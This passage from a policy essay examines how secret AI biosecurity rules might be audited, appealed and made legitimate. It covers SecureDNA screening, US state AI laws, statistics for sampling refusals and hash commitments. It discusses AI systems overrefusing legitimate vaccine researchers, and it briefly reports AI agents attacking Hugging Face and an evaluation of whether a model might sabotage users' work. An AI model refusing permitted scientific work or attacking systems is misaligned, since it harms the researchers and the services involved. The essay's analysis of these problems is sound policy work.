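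A scientist who wants the material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on. The data and code are in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Rules also cover releasing material once the danger has fallen and handing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely.

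In 2012, officials had no practical way to send the withheld details of the H5N1 papers to the people who needed them, a gap that IBBIS fills. Microsoft believes the IBBIS arrangement was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. But Microsoft announced it before anyone could know how quickly the committee would decide or how often it would refuse honest scientists. An agreement not to share also does little to stop someone who lied on the application.

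The comparison with computer security has a limit too. Once a software company fixes a flaw, the details are mostly harmless. DNA companies can also improve their screening, but nobody can issue a fix for people's vulnerability to a virus. Some biological information might therefore stay sensitive for decades.

The same approach can govern who uses an AI model as well as who sees a dataset. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which drew on interviews with more than 20 experts, recommends stricter access for riskier tools, balanced against the need for equitable access. *Science* published the five levels of pathogen data at about the same time, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the two proposals as complementary. A scheme like this could matter more to the vaccine group than seeing the whole boundary, because the group mainly needs to know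 what it may do itself.

### Checking an order against a hidden list

DNA suppliers have a version of the same problem, because the list they screen orders against could help an attacker and the orders may contain trade secrets. SecureDNA, a free screening system from a Swiss foundation, is designed to let a supplier check an order without reading the list or revealing the order. Baum and colleagues describe how it works:

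1. The supplier's software cuts the order into short pieces and disguises each one with a random value.
2. It sends the disguised pieces to several servers, each of which holds part of a secret key. They scramble the pieces without learning what they are.
3. The supplier's software removes the disguise, which leaves a scrambled code for each piece.
4. It sends these codes to a database of dangerous sequences that have been through the same scrambling. A match can lead to an alert or a denial.

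The scrambling can't be reversed, so people can't turn a code back into DNA. Without the secret key, someone could still scramble many known sequences and see which ones matched the list. The servers prevent this by limiting how many pieces they process, and no single server holds enough of the key to scramble sequences alone.

SecureDNA's developers tested it on 67 million letters of DNA from real orders. It would have denied 0.41% of the genes, and the developers found that every denied gene was closely related to something on the list. A laboratory with a legitimate need can get an electronic exemption from its institution's biosafety officer, and the system notifies the officer when someone uses the exemption. The vaccine group could therefore order the DNA it was entitled to without seeing the rest of the list.

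Baum and colleagues write that nobody needs to hold the complete list in readable form. A scientist who spotted a new threat could add it without telling even the people who run the database. This is an ingenious way to address the attention hazard, but it makes mistakes hard to find, because nobody would be able to object if someone added a harmless sequence. When the developers described the system, they hadn't relied on this feature, because every entry was a publicly known hazard.

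An independent review by Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, is more cautious. It describes a curator who does know the list. The reviewers also found a weakness in how parts of the system confirmed each other's identity, which in some circumstances could have let someone get round the limits that protect the list. They told the developers privately, and a later version of the software fixed it. Keeping the list secret depended on the ordinary engineering around the cryptography as well as the cryptography itself.

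The developers told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards, but that secrecy mattered for the relatively few new ones. The reviewers still considered secrecy an important goal, and pointed out that a much simpler system would be enough if it wasn't.

An AI company couldn't use the same method for ordinary conversations. SecureDNA looks for exact matches, and handles altered sequences by predicting many of the alterations and adding them to the list. Questions can be worded in too many ways to predict, and changing one word would produce a completely different code. The method is better suited to models that generate DNA or protein sequences, because a developer could check the output against the hidden list before the user saw it.

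## How can a secret boundary be held to account?

If a company publishes only the broad category and keeps its task descriptions and blocked examples private, most people can't tell whether the boundary is in the right place, but someone could still check it for them. Judges and officials have reviewed government secrets for decades, with mixed results. Several American states now have laws on checking AI companies, but none requires an auditor to assess whether a company's biology rules are any good.

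### What an outsider needs

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship. Someone has to explain their conduct to a "forum", which can ask questions and pass judgment, and they may then face consequences. For a rule about what an AI model refuses, this comes to four parts:

1. someone who is entitled to an explanation;
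2. access to the criteria behind the decision;
3. a standard for judging those criteria;
4. a power to correct mistakes.

Keeping the rule secret denies outsiders access to it, which also weakens explanation and correction. The company can still explain a refusal to the vaccine group, but the group can't tell whether the explanation is true. A regulator that can't see the rule wouldn't know what to correct, even if it had the power to order a correction.

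A company can restore access to its rules without publishing them by showing them to a few people who promise to keep them secret. It then matters a great deal who chooses and pays these reviewers, and what happens if the company ignores them. If some of the rules came from classified indicators, the reviewers would also need security clearances.

Publishing the rules wouldn't supply the missing standard for judging them. Nobody has settled how many vaccine developers a company may turn away to stop one attacker, so even a reviewer who had read every rule might not know what counts as a mistake.

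### How the United States reviews its own secrets

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Clinton created in 1995, is a fairly encouraging precedent. Someone who fails to get an agency to declassify a document can eventually appeal to this panel of senior officials from several departments, the National Archives and the White House. The members read the whole document and can overrule the agency, whose head can then appeal only to the president. In its first two decades, the panel released all or part of about seven in ten documents it considered.

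This suggests that agencies withhold too much when nobody checks, though it doesn't show that 70% of all secrets are unnecessary, because people appeal when they think they can win and many of the documents are decades old. An AI company that fears the blame for an attack may well withhold too much for the same reason. The panel's worst fault is delay. Some appeals wait for years, which is harder for a vaccine developer to put up with than for a historian. The panel also can't release Restricted Data, because a statute protects it and the panel's powers come from a presidential order.

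The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has a worse reputation. Under a 1978 law, its judges decide in secret whether the government may monitor particular people for intelligence purposes. By the end of 2012 they had rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. The court's presiding judge answered critics in 2013 by reporting that about a quarter of applications in one three-month period had changed substantively after the court's questions. So the court has more influence than the low number of rejections suggests, though it's hard to know how much more.

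Usually only the government's lawyers appear before the court, which is a more serious weakness. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved all four, because they could only read what the FBI gave them. The court also spent years approving the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the public learned about from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court heard from both sides and ruled that the statute didn't authorise the collection.

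Congress responded in 2015 by having the court appoint outside lawyers to argue the other side in important cases. A cleared panel that reviewed a company's biology rules would probably need something similar, such as a virologist to argue for the people a rule blocks. Unlike most auditors, the panel could judge the rules themselves, but it would still depend on the company to show it all of them.

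### Annual auditors and resident evaluators

An auditor with full access could compare the written rules with the classifier's training data, read the records of past changes, and test whether the classifier does what the rules require. This should reveal broken promises and badly trained classifiers. But an auditor who visits once a year would mostly see decisions that had already been made. Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology rules in several weeks, so it could introduce a rule that blocks thousands of scientists and withdraw it between two visits.

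An evaluator who works inside the company all year could see much more, including draft rules, objections that managers overruled, and safeguards weakened shortly before a launch. Banking regulators have long used this method. When JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on one set of trades in 2012, roughly 100 federal examiners were working at the bank, but apparently none in the office that made the trades. An AI evaluator would therefore need the right to go wherever the biology rules are written.

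Evaluators who work inside a company can also become too friendly with it. Carmen Segarra, an examiner the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had placed at Goldman Sachs, lost her job in 2012 and later released recordings she had secretly made of colleagues who seemed reluctant to confront Goldman. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her for being tough. Rotating evaluators between companies might help, but few people have the necessary skills, and each rotation would send someone who knows one company's secrets to work at a rival.

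Money can compromise an outsider too. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, puts the investigation's computing cost at about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits. METR also used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An investigator that can't afford to work without the company's help is in a weak position if the company objects to its questions, though these facts don't show that METR was lenient.

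Outsiders have occasionally read a company's risk report without the redactions. In 2025 METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users' work. METR commented on drafts and agreed that the risk was very low, though it criticised parts of the reasoning. The review could improve the report's argument but couldn't affect the original decision to release the model, which had been on sale since May, and it didn't cover biology. There seems to be no public example of an outsider reading a company's full biological criteria and getting a rule changed as a result.

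### What the law required in late 2026

Three states had passed laws on the safety of the most advanced models by then. California has three statutes, and the six companies that signed the White House accord also accepted voluntary commitments. The laws and commitments differ in who checks what.

| Law or agreement | Who checks the company | Would the checker see the biology rules? | What can stay hidden |
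|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | no required auditor | no | trade secrets and details that bear on cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| California SB 813 | a state-approved verifier, if the company wants one | only if the company agrees | verifiers can redact their own annual reports on the same grounds |
| California AB 1405 | registered auditors, from 2029 | depends on the audit | the auditor reports to the company |
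| Illinois SB 315 | an independent auditor every year, from 2028 | possibly | the same kinds of detail as in SB 53, even from the state |
| New York RAISE Act | no required auditor | no | probably much the same as in SB 53 |
| White House accord | an outside auditor or evaluator | not specified | everything, since companies don't promise to publish the results |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. A company that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. The framework must explain how the company uses third parties to assess risks, but the law doesn't require the company to hire any. According to CalMatters'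 *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

The two newer Californian laws are about the auditors. SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". These bodies must show they can assess the risks of an AI system, which is a wider job than checking compliance, so a company could ask one to judge its biology rules, though no company has to. The main incentive is that a court can take an audit into account if someone sues over harm from a model, though the audit doesn't settle the case. The agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, but the law doesn't mention biologists.

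AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell certain audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that auditors can't audit a company if they have an interest likely to impair their objectivity, and that the public can report an auditor's misconduct. These provisions could expose a corrupt auditor, but they won't reveal a bad rule unless somebody has hired an auditor to look for one.

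Illinois has gone furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the law requires the company to publish. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes.

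The law doesn't make a company publish the rules behind its biology classifier, so to see them the auditor would have to argue that they were reasonably necessary. I think that argument should succeed if the framework promises a classifier, because it would be hard to check the promise without knowing what the classifier is for. But the auditor reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, which mostly means writing a framework and following it. A company that had carefully applied a foolish biology rule would pass. The auditor might not notice the problem, because auditors must have access to expertise in AI safety but not in biology.

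State officials see even less than the auditor. The company sends them a redacted report, and if they ask for access, they still get the redacted version. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The law exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from public records requests, so the legislature may have expected them to obtain one sometimes. Perhaps the attorney general, who alone can sue for the law's penalties, could demand the full report in a lawsuit. The penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

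The California and Illinois definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that is available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. That is sensible, but people could disagree about whether the exclusion covers an answer that a model assembles from 20 public papers. The definitions also cover only harm. A company that refused to help every vaccine developer in Illinois would not have created a catastrophic risk, so an auditor would have no obvious reason to mention the refusals.

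New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, is a disclosure law like SB 53, and Cooley (2026) points out that it doesn't require audits either. Large developers must also tell the state who they are and whom to contact.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord of September 29, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page with four layers of checks: internal controls on subjects that include biosecurity, an internal team that tests those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method.

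According to the accord's text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so if Anthropic intends its classifier to block all virology and it does, the auditor has nothing to report. The accord is still useful because the auditor could catch a classifier that doesn't work, and it may cover biosecurity controls sooner than the Illinois audits will.

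The European Commission can already ask for more than any of these auditors, but it too is mainly looking for catastrophic risk.

The government could write the standard that auditors apply. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes that licensed private auditors enforce biosecurity safeguards. The government would define the safety outcomes, and the technical standards would come from NIST or CAISI. The auditors could then fail a company for having the wrong rule. The outcomes would have to include access for legitimate scientists, or the auditors would push every company towards refusing more requests.

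### An audit of 1,000 refusals

Suppose a company refused 200,000 biology requests last year. An auditor picks 1,000 of them at random, reads each one with the help of biologists, and decides that 300 were legitimate. The best estimate is that 30% of all the refusals were mistaken, and the uncertainty from sampling is easy to calculate:

- standard error: √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points;
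- 95% confidence interval: 30 ± (1.96 × 1.45), or about 27.2% to 32.8%.

If an auditor repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share. For this company, the interval corresponds to roughly 54,000 to 66,000 legitimate requests. This range is precise enough to act on, and the company could publish it without revealing any of its rules.

The interval is too narrow if the requests aren't independent. For example, one virologist might have sent the same question 20 times. If the sample came from 200 users with five requests each, and requests from the same user had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would grow by a factor of √3 and the interval would be about 25% to 35%.

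The formula doesn't account for a bigger uncertainty, which is what counts as "legitimate". The auditor may have accepted a false story, or rejected an honest request that was badly worded. The result also depends on whose rule the auditor applies. Perhaps 280 of the 300 requests were dual-use virology, which the company meant to block. An auditor checking compliance would then report 20 mistakes in the 1,000 requests, or 2%, while an auditor checking whether honest scientists got help would report 30%, even if the two agreed about the facts of every request.

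The chance that a scientist gets refused is also different from the 30%, because it depends on how many legitimate requests the company receives. About 60,000 wrongful refusals would be 1% of 6 million legitimate biology requests, but 10% of 600,000. A company that publishes an error rate should therefore publish the number of requests it divided by. It should also publish separate figures for fields such as virology, since a low average could hide a field in which the company refuses almost every request.

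Above all, a sample of refusals leaves out the requests the model answered, so it can't show how often the model helped someone it should have refused. The company could get a perfect score on wrongful refusals by having the model refuse only requests that state an intent to kill and answer everything else.

Sampling a model's answers works badly as a check when harmful answers are rare. Suppose the model gave 10 million biology answers and 10 of them were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a one in 1,000 chance of including a harmful answer. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, an auditor would need to read about 2.6 million answers and recognise a harmful one on sight. If the auditor read 1,000 answers and found none harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 harmful answers.

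So the auditor would do better to look where trouble is likely, such as answers that the classifier nearly blocked or accounts that triggered several alarms. The auditor could also send harmful test requests. If the system blocked 300 out of 300, its failure rate on requests of that kind would probably be below 1%, but the test wouldn't cover kinds of request the auditor hadn't thought of. The random sample is still worth taking because it might turn up something nobody was looking for.

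### Appeals for people who can't see the rule

The vaccine group might learn from an audit that the company makes a lot of mistakes, but it wants an answer to its own question, which an appeal could provide. A reviewer who hadn't written the rule would read the request, the group's credentials and the secret criteria, and then uphold the refusal, release the answer or admit the group to trusted access. The company would have to set a deadline in days, since an outbreak could spread during the review.

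The American no-fly list shows what can go wrong with appeals of this kind. People who were kept off a plane could complain to the government, but officials wouldn't tell them whether they were on the list or why. In 2014 a federal judge ruled that this violated the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The government then began telling American citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the list and, in some cases, giving them an unclassified summary of the reasons. A private company doesn't have the same constitutional duty, but it could copy the remedy. If it replied "We restrict this work to approved institutions," the vaccine group would know what to do next, while an attacker who got the same reply would learn almost nothing.

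Appeals would also help the company decide which rules to rewrite, for example if reviewers overturned half of the refusals under one rule and hardly any under another. But appeals would only reveal mistakes that someone bothers to contest. A student who is wrongly refused may just switch to another model, and an attacker who got a useful answer won't appeal.

### Whistleblowers and expiry dates

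Employees are the people most likely to know that a company has misled its auditor. California and Illinois forbid AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report internally, and in Illinois the employee gets monthly updates. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees in California can sue over retaliation themselves. New York's act does not protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

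These protections would probably cover a safety engineer who reported that managers had secretly weakened the biology classifier to win customers. They don't cover an outside virologist who advised on the rules, because both laws protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who thought the rules blocked too much medical research would have nothing to report under either law, unless the company had lied about the rules or broken its own framework.

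The company could give every secret rule an expiry date, perhaps a year away, and drop the rule unless somebody renewed it with written reasons. Rules would then come up for review even if nobody came forward. This would catch rules that made sense when a danger was new but now cover textbook material. The Air Force's declassified radar tiles might not have stayed under a secrecy order for five more years if the order had expired by default. A rushed official can renew every rule without reading it, so an auditor should check the reasons as well as the dates. California and Illinois already make large developers review their frameworks every year, but don't require them to review each rule in a classifier.

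### Proving that nobody changed the rule afterwards

After a scandal, a company could rewrite a secret rule and claim the rule had never changed. A cryptographic commitment can prevent this without revealing the rule. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. With a common function called SHA-256, the string has 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string.

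Suppose the company wants to commit to its secret rule about greyleaf, the imaginary grain mould:

1. It writes the rule in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It calculates the hash of the file and publishes the hash with the date. The rule and the random number stay secret.
3. A year later, an auditor asks to see the rule that was in force on that date. The company hands over the file.
4. The auditor calculates the hash again. If it matches the published one, the file is the same.

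Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so the company can't swap in a better rule unnoticed. The random number stops outsiders from checking guesses about the rule. Without it, someone who suspected that the rule mentioned greyleaf could write out likely versions, calculate their hashes and look for a match.

The company could commit to each rule separately. If the vaccine group appealed, the reviewer could confirm the one relevant rule without seeing the rest. The company should also number its commitments and publish them in one place, because otherwise it could commit to ten alternative rules and later reveal whichever looked best.

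This takes little effort, and a company could start immediately. But a commitment proves only that a file existed and hasn't changed. The classifier may never have followed it, so the company should also commit to the classifier itself and let the auditor run that exact version on test requests. A commitment also doesn't show that a rule is right, since a rule that wrongly blocked vaccine research from the start would still have a valid hash.

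## How could the decision be divided, and what would make it legitimate?

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its rule on vaccine research without asking whether the company had the right to make it. That right could be shared, with a legislature choosing the principle, an expert body writing the specification, and the company deciding each request. Whether people should accept the result depends on what makes a decision legitimate.

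### Three reasons to accept a decision

One reason a decision can be legitimate is that the people it affects consented to it, directly or through representatives. John Locke argued in 1689 that governments need the consent of the people they govern, and that people can give it tacitly, for example by using a country's roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship asleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule merely by staying aboard.

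The group behind the vaccine request accepted the company's usage policy when it signed up, but its consent means little if no other model is as good. The people an attacker might infect never agreed to the policy at all. An elected legislature can speak for both groups, though only in its own country. Officials acting by executive order have a weaker claim to speak for them, and their decisions may not last. President Biden's definition of a dangerous AI model lasted less than 15 months. Scientific panels and the Frontier Model Forum represent hardly anyone outside their own membership. International institutions have the consent of governments, but so far only for a general ban on biological weapons.

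Representatives can agree to a rule that voters aren't allowed to read, as members of Congress do when they oversee secret intelligence programmes, but some of the representatives have to read it.

People may also accept a decision because the procedure was fair. Norman Daniels and James Sabin worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, when American health insurers were deciding which treatments to pay for. They wanted insurers to publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and hear appeals, and they wanted someone to enforce these conditions. A company with secret biology rules can't fully publish its reasons, so appeals and enforcement matter more, but at present the company usually runs both. Government panels can do better, as the American biosecurity board did in 2012 when it published its vote on the bird flu papers and the minority's reasons.

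The remaining reason is good results. If a company's boundary really prevented attacks and rarely obstructed medicine, many people would put up with the company's lack of a mandate. But nobody can observe attacks that didn't happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year without a boundary, and 0.5% with one:

- chance of ten quiet years without the boundary: 0.99^10 = 90.4%;
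- chance of ten quiet years with it: 0.995^10 = 95.1%.

A quiet decade is therefore almost no evidence that the boundary works. A quiet period would have to last about 600 years to favour the boundary by 20 to 1, because (0.995 ÷ 0.99)^n reaches 20 when n is about 595.

Anyone who claims that a decision is legitimate because of its results therefore has to rely on indirect measures, such as how often hired testers get past the safeguards and how many verified scientists get the help they need. A company could easily choose measures that make it look good, so someone else should choose them.

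### Who defined the danger?

Some critics think the people offering to manage biological risk from AI have had too much influence over how everyone else sees it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) observes that media reports "often featuring influential figures like think tank or industry CEOs" shaped public debate and then policy. The paper reviews four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. One didn't compare the models with the internet. Of the three that did, two found no statistically significant uplift, and the third, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" without enough detail for readers to judge it. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, worked on all of those three.

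Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence available at the time did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They wanted researchers to study the whole path to an attack, including laboratories, skills and materials, instead of focusing on the information a model can provide.

A definition of the danger can also settle in advance whose concerns count. The research organisation RAND recently designed a defence strategy around events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the host of its podcast. A hospital doctor might worry more about a smaller, more likely outbreak, or about a vaccine that arrives late, but these concerns would carry little weight if officials used that scale to define the danger.

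The companies and institutes can reply that they have published results that don't support alarm. The critics' review includes a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100, and neither found significant uplift. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's work on the strategy, told Axios in August 2026 that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The critics have interests too, since four of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere or Mistral, which develop AI models and would have to obey any new rules. Doubting the evidence doesn't rule out working on safeguards, since another author, Stephen Casper, helped O'Brien and colleagues build their filter for hazardous training data.

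The studies in the review tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now very old. Anthropic says its newer models can provide significant uplift, but the critics objected partly to relying on companies' own assessments like this one. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a middle position. It argues that AI tools already let moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in worrying ways, but can't invent a virus from nothing or replace the materials needed to make one.

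The newer evidence is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about who supplies the evidence. A legislature could partly address that complaint by paying for its own research and hearing from sceptics before it adopts anyone's definition.

### Four proposals for sharing the task

An early proposal, *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), called for national laws that would let a government agency evaluate a narrow class of advanced biological models before release. A model would qualify if its developer had used more than 10^26 computing operations and very large quantities of biological data, or less computation on especially sensitive data that wasn't widely accessible. Officials would work with outside experts to set thresholds in advance. One suggested test would measure how much of a harmless pathogen's synthesis an AI-controlled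 robot could complete on its own. The agency could restrict access to a model that did worryingly well, but officials would start "with a presumption toward openness".

Bloomfield and colleagues pointed out that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary promises to protect human research subjects, and saw no reason to rely on them for biological AI models. In their data, 18 of the 20 biological models trained with the most computation had an American author, so an American agency could have overseen much of the field.

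The Belfer Center, a policy research centre at Harvard, proposes letting licensed private auditors impose requirements and fines on AI developers to achieve outcomes the government chooses. The idea comes from the economist Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which the system would regulate. The centre warns that auditors who depend on developers for money could repeat the failures of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It therefore wants developers to fund the system without choosing or directly paying their own auditors, and it wants limits on auditors taking jobs at companies they have audited.

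The report argues for this over direct regulation because Congress is slow and experts cost more than government agencies usually pay. But the auditors would need the same scarce experts. The report also discusses compulsory insurance, under which safer companies would pay lower premiums. Insurers would have trouble setting those premiums because there are hardly any attacks to learn from, which is also why results are a poor guide to legitimacy.

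RAND (2026) proposes nine measures that reinforce one another. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands screening of materials and their buyers. Three aim to deter attackers through early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response to an outbreak. The last two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments. A lone attacker might give up when a model refuses to help or a supplier turns down an order. A state weapons programme can get round both obstacles and may respond only to the risk of getting caught.

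Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, would have officials agree on triggers before a crisis and pair each one with an action. He describes using this method in 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already settled on sustained transmission between people as the sign of a possible pandemic. The hospital data showed nothing unusual, so he advised against alerting the president. Panjabi complains that the voluntary White House accord leaves companies largely responsible for deciding when a risk is serious enough to act on. He suggests three triggers for AI:

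1. Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. The paired action is independent testing of models before release.
2. Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. The paired action is to require watermarks and tracing tools for biological design software.
3. AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous laboratory work requires. The paired action is wider screening by DNA suppliers, makers of DNA synthesis machines, and laboratories that customers control remotely.

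The US National Academies also support waiting for evidence before imposing restrictions. Their "if-then" recommendation appears in *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025).

None of the four proposals is organised around principle, specification and ruling, so some entries in this table are inferences.

| Proposal | Who would choose the principle | Who would write the specification | Who would make the ruling |
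|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and colleagues | the legislature | a government agency, with outside experts | the agency, but only on whole models |
| Belfer Center | the government | government standards bodies and licensed auditors | the company, subject to audits and fines |
| RAND | no single body | companies, suppliers and agencies, each for its own safeguards | whoever operates the safeguard |
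| Panjabi | the government | officials, who agree on triggers in advance | officials on the triggers, companies on requests |

### Two tests of the proposals

Under the 2024 proposal, officials would test whether a specialised model could help a virus evade immunity, so the models most useful to the vaccine group would be among those most likely to be restricted. The officials would assess only the model, so someone else would still have to assess the group and rule on its request.

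A licensed auditor could help indirectly by penalising a company that refused too many scientists, if the government had made scientists' access one of its outcomes. Panjabi explicitly excludes "AI answered a dangerous biological question" as a trigger, so under his plan the company would still handle the request alone.

RAND's measures could help the group or bring it under suspicion. The group might get better answers through managed access, another name for trusted access. But it might also ask several AI models about vaccine escape, order DNA from two suppliers and buy equipment elsewhere. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* describes activity spread across models and suppliers as the kind of pattern officials could detect by combining their information. Real vaccine research would produce a similar pattern, so someone would need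 to confirm the group's approval before the police contacted it.

The proposals differ more when a model gains a new ability. Suppose a company revises its biology rules every January. In March it updates its model, which can now tell a beginner from a photograph why an experiment failed, an ability the rules don't cover.

The agency in the 2024 proposal might never test the update, because a chatbot trained mostly on prose could fall outside the class of biological models. The agency could widen the class, but that would take time. A licensed auditor could change its requirements as soon as it noticed the problem, without waiting for Congress. RAND's later safeguards would keep working even if nobody noticed, since a DNA supplier checks an order the same way no matter how the customer learned what to buy.

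Panjabi's first trigger fits this case well because it describes what a person can achieve rather than relying on a list of subjects. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* raises a similar objection to static lists in DNA screening. But without independent testing before March, no one would have discovered the ability in time. A supplier might also fail to recognise an AI-generated sequence without the watermarks that the second trigger is supposed to prompt. Some of Panjabi's actions therefore have to come before their triggers, and officials would still need to decide what to do next, such as whether to order the company to switch off the new feature.

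Someone also has to look for new abilities between revisions. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory for AI Biological Tools* describes a website that will continuously track specialised biological software. An earlier index, which RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, examined 57 advanced tools and gave 13 its highest level of concern. The website will publish summaries, but only trusted governments will see the detailed assessments. An agency could use these to update its rules quickly, but it would depend on RAND's judgement about what to look for.

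### The limit that open-weight models impose

All of these arrangements depend on somebody still being able to change the model or control who uses it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer enforce its boundary on the copies. RAND found in 2026 that people can cheaply and easily remove the safeguards from highly capable open-weight models. A court could order the developer to stop distributing the model, and an auditor could fine the developer, but people who had already downloaded the weights would keep them.

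The decision to release the weights therefore also decides every later request, including requests nobody has imagined yet. Most developers make that decision without adequate tests, by the standards Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they reviewed, all released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, only one met all the evaluation standards and most met none. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards that set clear thresholds for release.

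A complete ban on open weights would also have serious drawbacks. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies argued that defenders need capable models too. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked its investigation, so it turned to open-weight models. A vaccine group in a country without trusted access could make a similar argument. Some signatories sell chips or cloud services to people who run these models, so their motives are mixed.

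If nobody can enforce a boundary after release, people who want one have to act earlier or later. Acting earlier means removing hazardous material from the training data, or restricting who can obtain the most dangerous new data, as the Biosecurity Data Levels would do. This is more likely to work with data that isn't public yet. Bloomfield and colleagues report that within weeks of the release of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, other scientists had added data on a harmless family among the excluded human viruses.

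Acting later means checking who buys DNA, equipment and other materials. The supplier can ask for an address and contact the buyer's institution, so it can judge the vaccine group better than a chatbot can. The Belfer Center wants American law to require suppliers to screen every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), from private customers as well as federally funded ones. The government would look for buyers who split a dangerous sequence across several orders. A bill to make screening compulsory has stalled in Congress.

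Materials checks aren't enough on their own either. Bloomfield and colleagues argued that skilled people could get around DNA suppliers, and wanted both DNA order screening and model evaluations. RAND adds that several of its measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. But officials who can't recall a model still have some influence over who can buy the materials it describes.

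### When the decision-makers disagree

Suppose an American agency orders companies to block detailed help with vaccine escape, the European Commission sees no need for this, and an auditor reports that one of those companies already refuses too many scientists. All three could be doing their jobs sensibly.

One solution is to give a different body final authority over each decision. The legislature would settle disputes about the principle, an expert board would settle disputes about the specification, and an independent reviewer would hear appeals about particular requests. The auditor's complaint would go to the board, which could narrow the American rule without reconsidering whether companies should help with weapons at all.

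Another common arrangement is a minimum standard, under which a company may refuse more than the government requires but never less. This is easy to enforce, but it doesn't protect the vaccine group from an overcautious company. The government could also require companies to answer certain kinds of questions from verified scientists. An American company might challenge that requirement in court as compelled speech, so it might be easier to defend as a condition in government contracts.

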